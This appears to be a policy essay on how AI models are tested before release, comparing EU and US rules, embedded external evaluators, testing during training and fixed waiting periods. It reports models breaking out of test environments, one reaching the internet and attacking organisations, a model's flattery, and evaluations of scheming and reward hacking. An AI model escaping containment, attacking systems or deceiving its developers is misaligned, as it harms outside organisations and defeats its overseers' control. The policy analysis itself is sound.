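In mid-2026 the government intervened more directly by restricting the public release of GPT-5.6 and placing export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 so that it could assess both models first. AI Futures Notes adds that the controls on Fable may also have delayed its use inside Anthropic, though not its development.

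Holding a model back doesn't by itself produce better tests, as the release of GPT-5.6 shows. The restriction on GPT-5.6 was in place by about late June, and GPT-5.6 Sol became available to the public on 9 July. METR had already published its results on 26 June, and two more weeks was not enough time to build the longer tasks it needed.

This kind of delay also has no set length, so a developer can't plan for it. Without a published list of tests, outsiders can't tell what the government checked. Export controls exist to protect national security, so officials probably didn't spend the time comparing how the models treat job applicants.

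| Measure | Legal force | Minimum testing time | Bias | Small updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | Adequate time, with 20 business days as an example | Only if the developer considers it a systemic risk | Only if they materially undermine the case for release |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Binding, New York's from 2027 | None | Not covered | Substantially modified versions only |
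| White House Accord | Voluntary | None in the announced deadlines | None in the announced deadlines | None in the announced deadlines |
| US limits on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 | Government restrictions on single models | Decided case by case | None reported | Not covered |

### Testing during training

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI models can endanger people before release, unlike cars, which mostly do so after they are sold. Thieves could steal an unreleased model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended aims while still in training. METR still considers testing before release necessary, but it also wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and, before training a model, to forecast what it will be able to do.

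Eighteen months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. This happened during safety testing, so a longer wait before public release would not have prevented it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In a post that Axios quotes, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research concluded that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

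UK AISI suggests testing a model whenever its risk is likely to have risen. This could be, for example, when a model in training overtakes the best existing models on general benchmarks, after a significant update or a new feature such as web search, or after outside research gives people new ways to use the model. Signatories to the EU code already agree to a lighter form of this, running quick, often automated tests at points they choose during development.

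Repeated testing is expensive, and the results go out of date as training continues. External evaluators who struggle to staff one short test before a launch would have to be available for months. Giving more people access to an unfinished model also creates more chances to steal it. The testing itself can be dangerous, as Hugging Face learned. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter test environments and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to contain something much smarter than its makers.

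The EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers break-ins that happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Stanciuc reports that by 6 December 2026 the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but had only sent them requests for information.

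### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Apollo Research proposed placing external evaluators inside the developer, where they could follow a model through training. It also argues for outside reviews of training runs. A reviewer could read confidential records and publish only the conclusion, which would make a developer's safety claims more credible without revealing its methods. If such reviews became normal practice, specialists could also use the same expertise at several companies.

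On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
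| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then possibly its monitoring systems | Not given |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Not given |

Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised on 12 September. OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs and says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord.

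Apollo can publish more freely than METR could with its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's staff had to approve. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request cuts because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish a finding based on what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

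Assessment this deep takes a lot of labour. Six Apollo staff working for four months will put in about four times as many hours as the same team could in 20 business days, all at a single company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the supply of outside assessors is still at an early stage. It also argues that their work can complement internal safety processes but not replace them, because internal teams know their own systems better.

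Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may also come to share the staff's assumptions, or have business reasons to please the company. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. None of the terms he quotes would let an assessor delay a launch.

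### Fixed waiting periods

A simpler proposal is to make every developer wait a set time between giving testers the finished model and releasing it to the public. This would change the incentives in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where each added precaution slows a team down. If every competitor has to wait four weeks, no developer falls behind by testing during that time, and none can release sooner by finishing its tests early.

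A wait before release needn't reduce the number of releases, because the developer can work on its next model in the meantime. A company that finishes a new model every 11 weeks would still release one every 11 weeks, but each would reach customers four weeks later. The delay would mostly affect customers, who would go without the better model for those four weeks, and the developer, which would lose revenue.

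A 28-day wait before launch is harder to apply when testers find a fault. Suppose they find one on day 15 and the developer takes five days to retrain the model. If the wait then starts again, the launch moves from day 28 to day 48, which gives the developer a reason to dismiss late findings or avoid looking for them. If the wait does not restart, testers get only eight days with the version people will use. A regulator could require a shorter repeat of the most important tests after a small repair, but somebody would have to judge which repairs were small.

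Urgent corrections need an exemption from longer testing requirements. Without one, OpenAI would have had to leave the flattering version of GPT‑4o in use for another four weeks. An exemption for rollbacks is easy to define because the earlier version has already been released to the public. An exemption for "safety fixes" would be easier to abuse.

A waiting period does not provide testers either. External evaluators would still need access to the model, computing power and suitable tests. Without these, they could learn little more in the four weeks than in one. The wait also starts too late to address harm that happens during development. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using new models in its own capabilities research addresses that earlier stage.

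### Which proposals would help with bias and everyday harms

Testing during training would help least with bias. Testing an unfinished model can reveal stereotypes from its training data, but much of what users experience comes from post-training, the system prompt and the product, as GPT‑4o's flattery and Grok's antisemitic posts did. UK AISI's idea of testing again after significant changes is more useful here, if "significant" includes changes to personality and instructions as well as abilities.

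Embedded evaluators could do much more to test for bias, though the four OpenAI agreements concentrate on alignment and safeguards. An assessor with access to real conversations could replay them with swapped names or nationalities. One with Goodfire's tools could look for biases in a model's internal representations. Evaluators could be assigned either task under the same kind of agreement.

A waiting period would help developers find faults they are willing to look for. Four weeks is enough to compare how a model treats several groups in several languages, and to have testers play distressed users in long conversations. A waiting period would have made little difference to Grok's edited photographs, because a tester could have discovered that problem in a minute.

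For harms like that, a rule about the result may work better than one about testing. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the EU was due to ban AI systems that generate sexual content without the subject's consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. A company that breaks such a ban can't defend itself by citing how long it tested. Biased hiring software instead falls under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 for stand-alone products.

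### The case against mandatory delay

AI Futures Notes argues against delaying public release out of concern about catastrophe. If a company holds back its best model but keeps using it internally, that model can help build a stronger successor while the public sees only older ones. If the successor were dangerous, its aims would have been formed in private, and by the time it was ready for release it might be too late to intervene. Meanwhile, officials and researchers would have been judging AI by models months out of date.

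The post therefore recommends delaying release only when the company also slows development and internal use. It also suggests that companies should publicly release a model that can automate AI research before using it for such research themselves. It concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public release helps competitors speed up their own research. The post describes its conclusions as tentative.

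Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had used internally for four months without a general release. The argument is much weaker for a four-week wait, which only slightly widens the gap between private and public models. It also applies less to testing a chatbot for bias, which doesn't require keeping a model from the public for months.

People lose something even from a short delay. Releasing a model that finds security flaws before criminals do a month late also harms people, though they are harder to identify than those harmed by a bad release. Delaying a big improvement does more harm than delaying a routine update, but existing tests are also more likely to miss something in a big improvement.

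A mandatory delay could also help less careful companies if it doesn't apply to them. The EU's rules apply to everyone who sells there, so all competitors in that market would have to wait. A rule in one American state might apply only to companies above a certain size, so a smaller, less careful rival could launch first. How much this matters depends on how close the competitors are. NIST put the best Chinese models about eight months behind the best American ones, so a four-week wait would use up about an eighth of that lead. For closer competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic, four weeks could determine which company has the better product on sale.

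Open-weight models are the hardest to include in a waiting period before release, but waiting is also most useful for them, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Commission can tell a developer to withdraw a model, but a developer without customers or offices in Europe has little to lose by ignoring the order. If delays made closed models less attractive, some businesses might move to downloadable models with weaker safeguards. A four-week wait is unlikely to cause many such moves, because replacing a model can take longer than that. An open-ended government restriction might cause more, because businesses can't plan around it.
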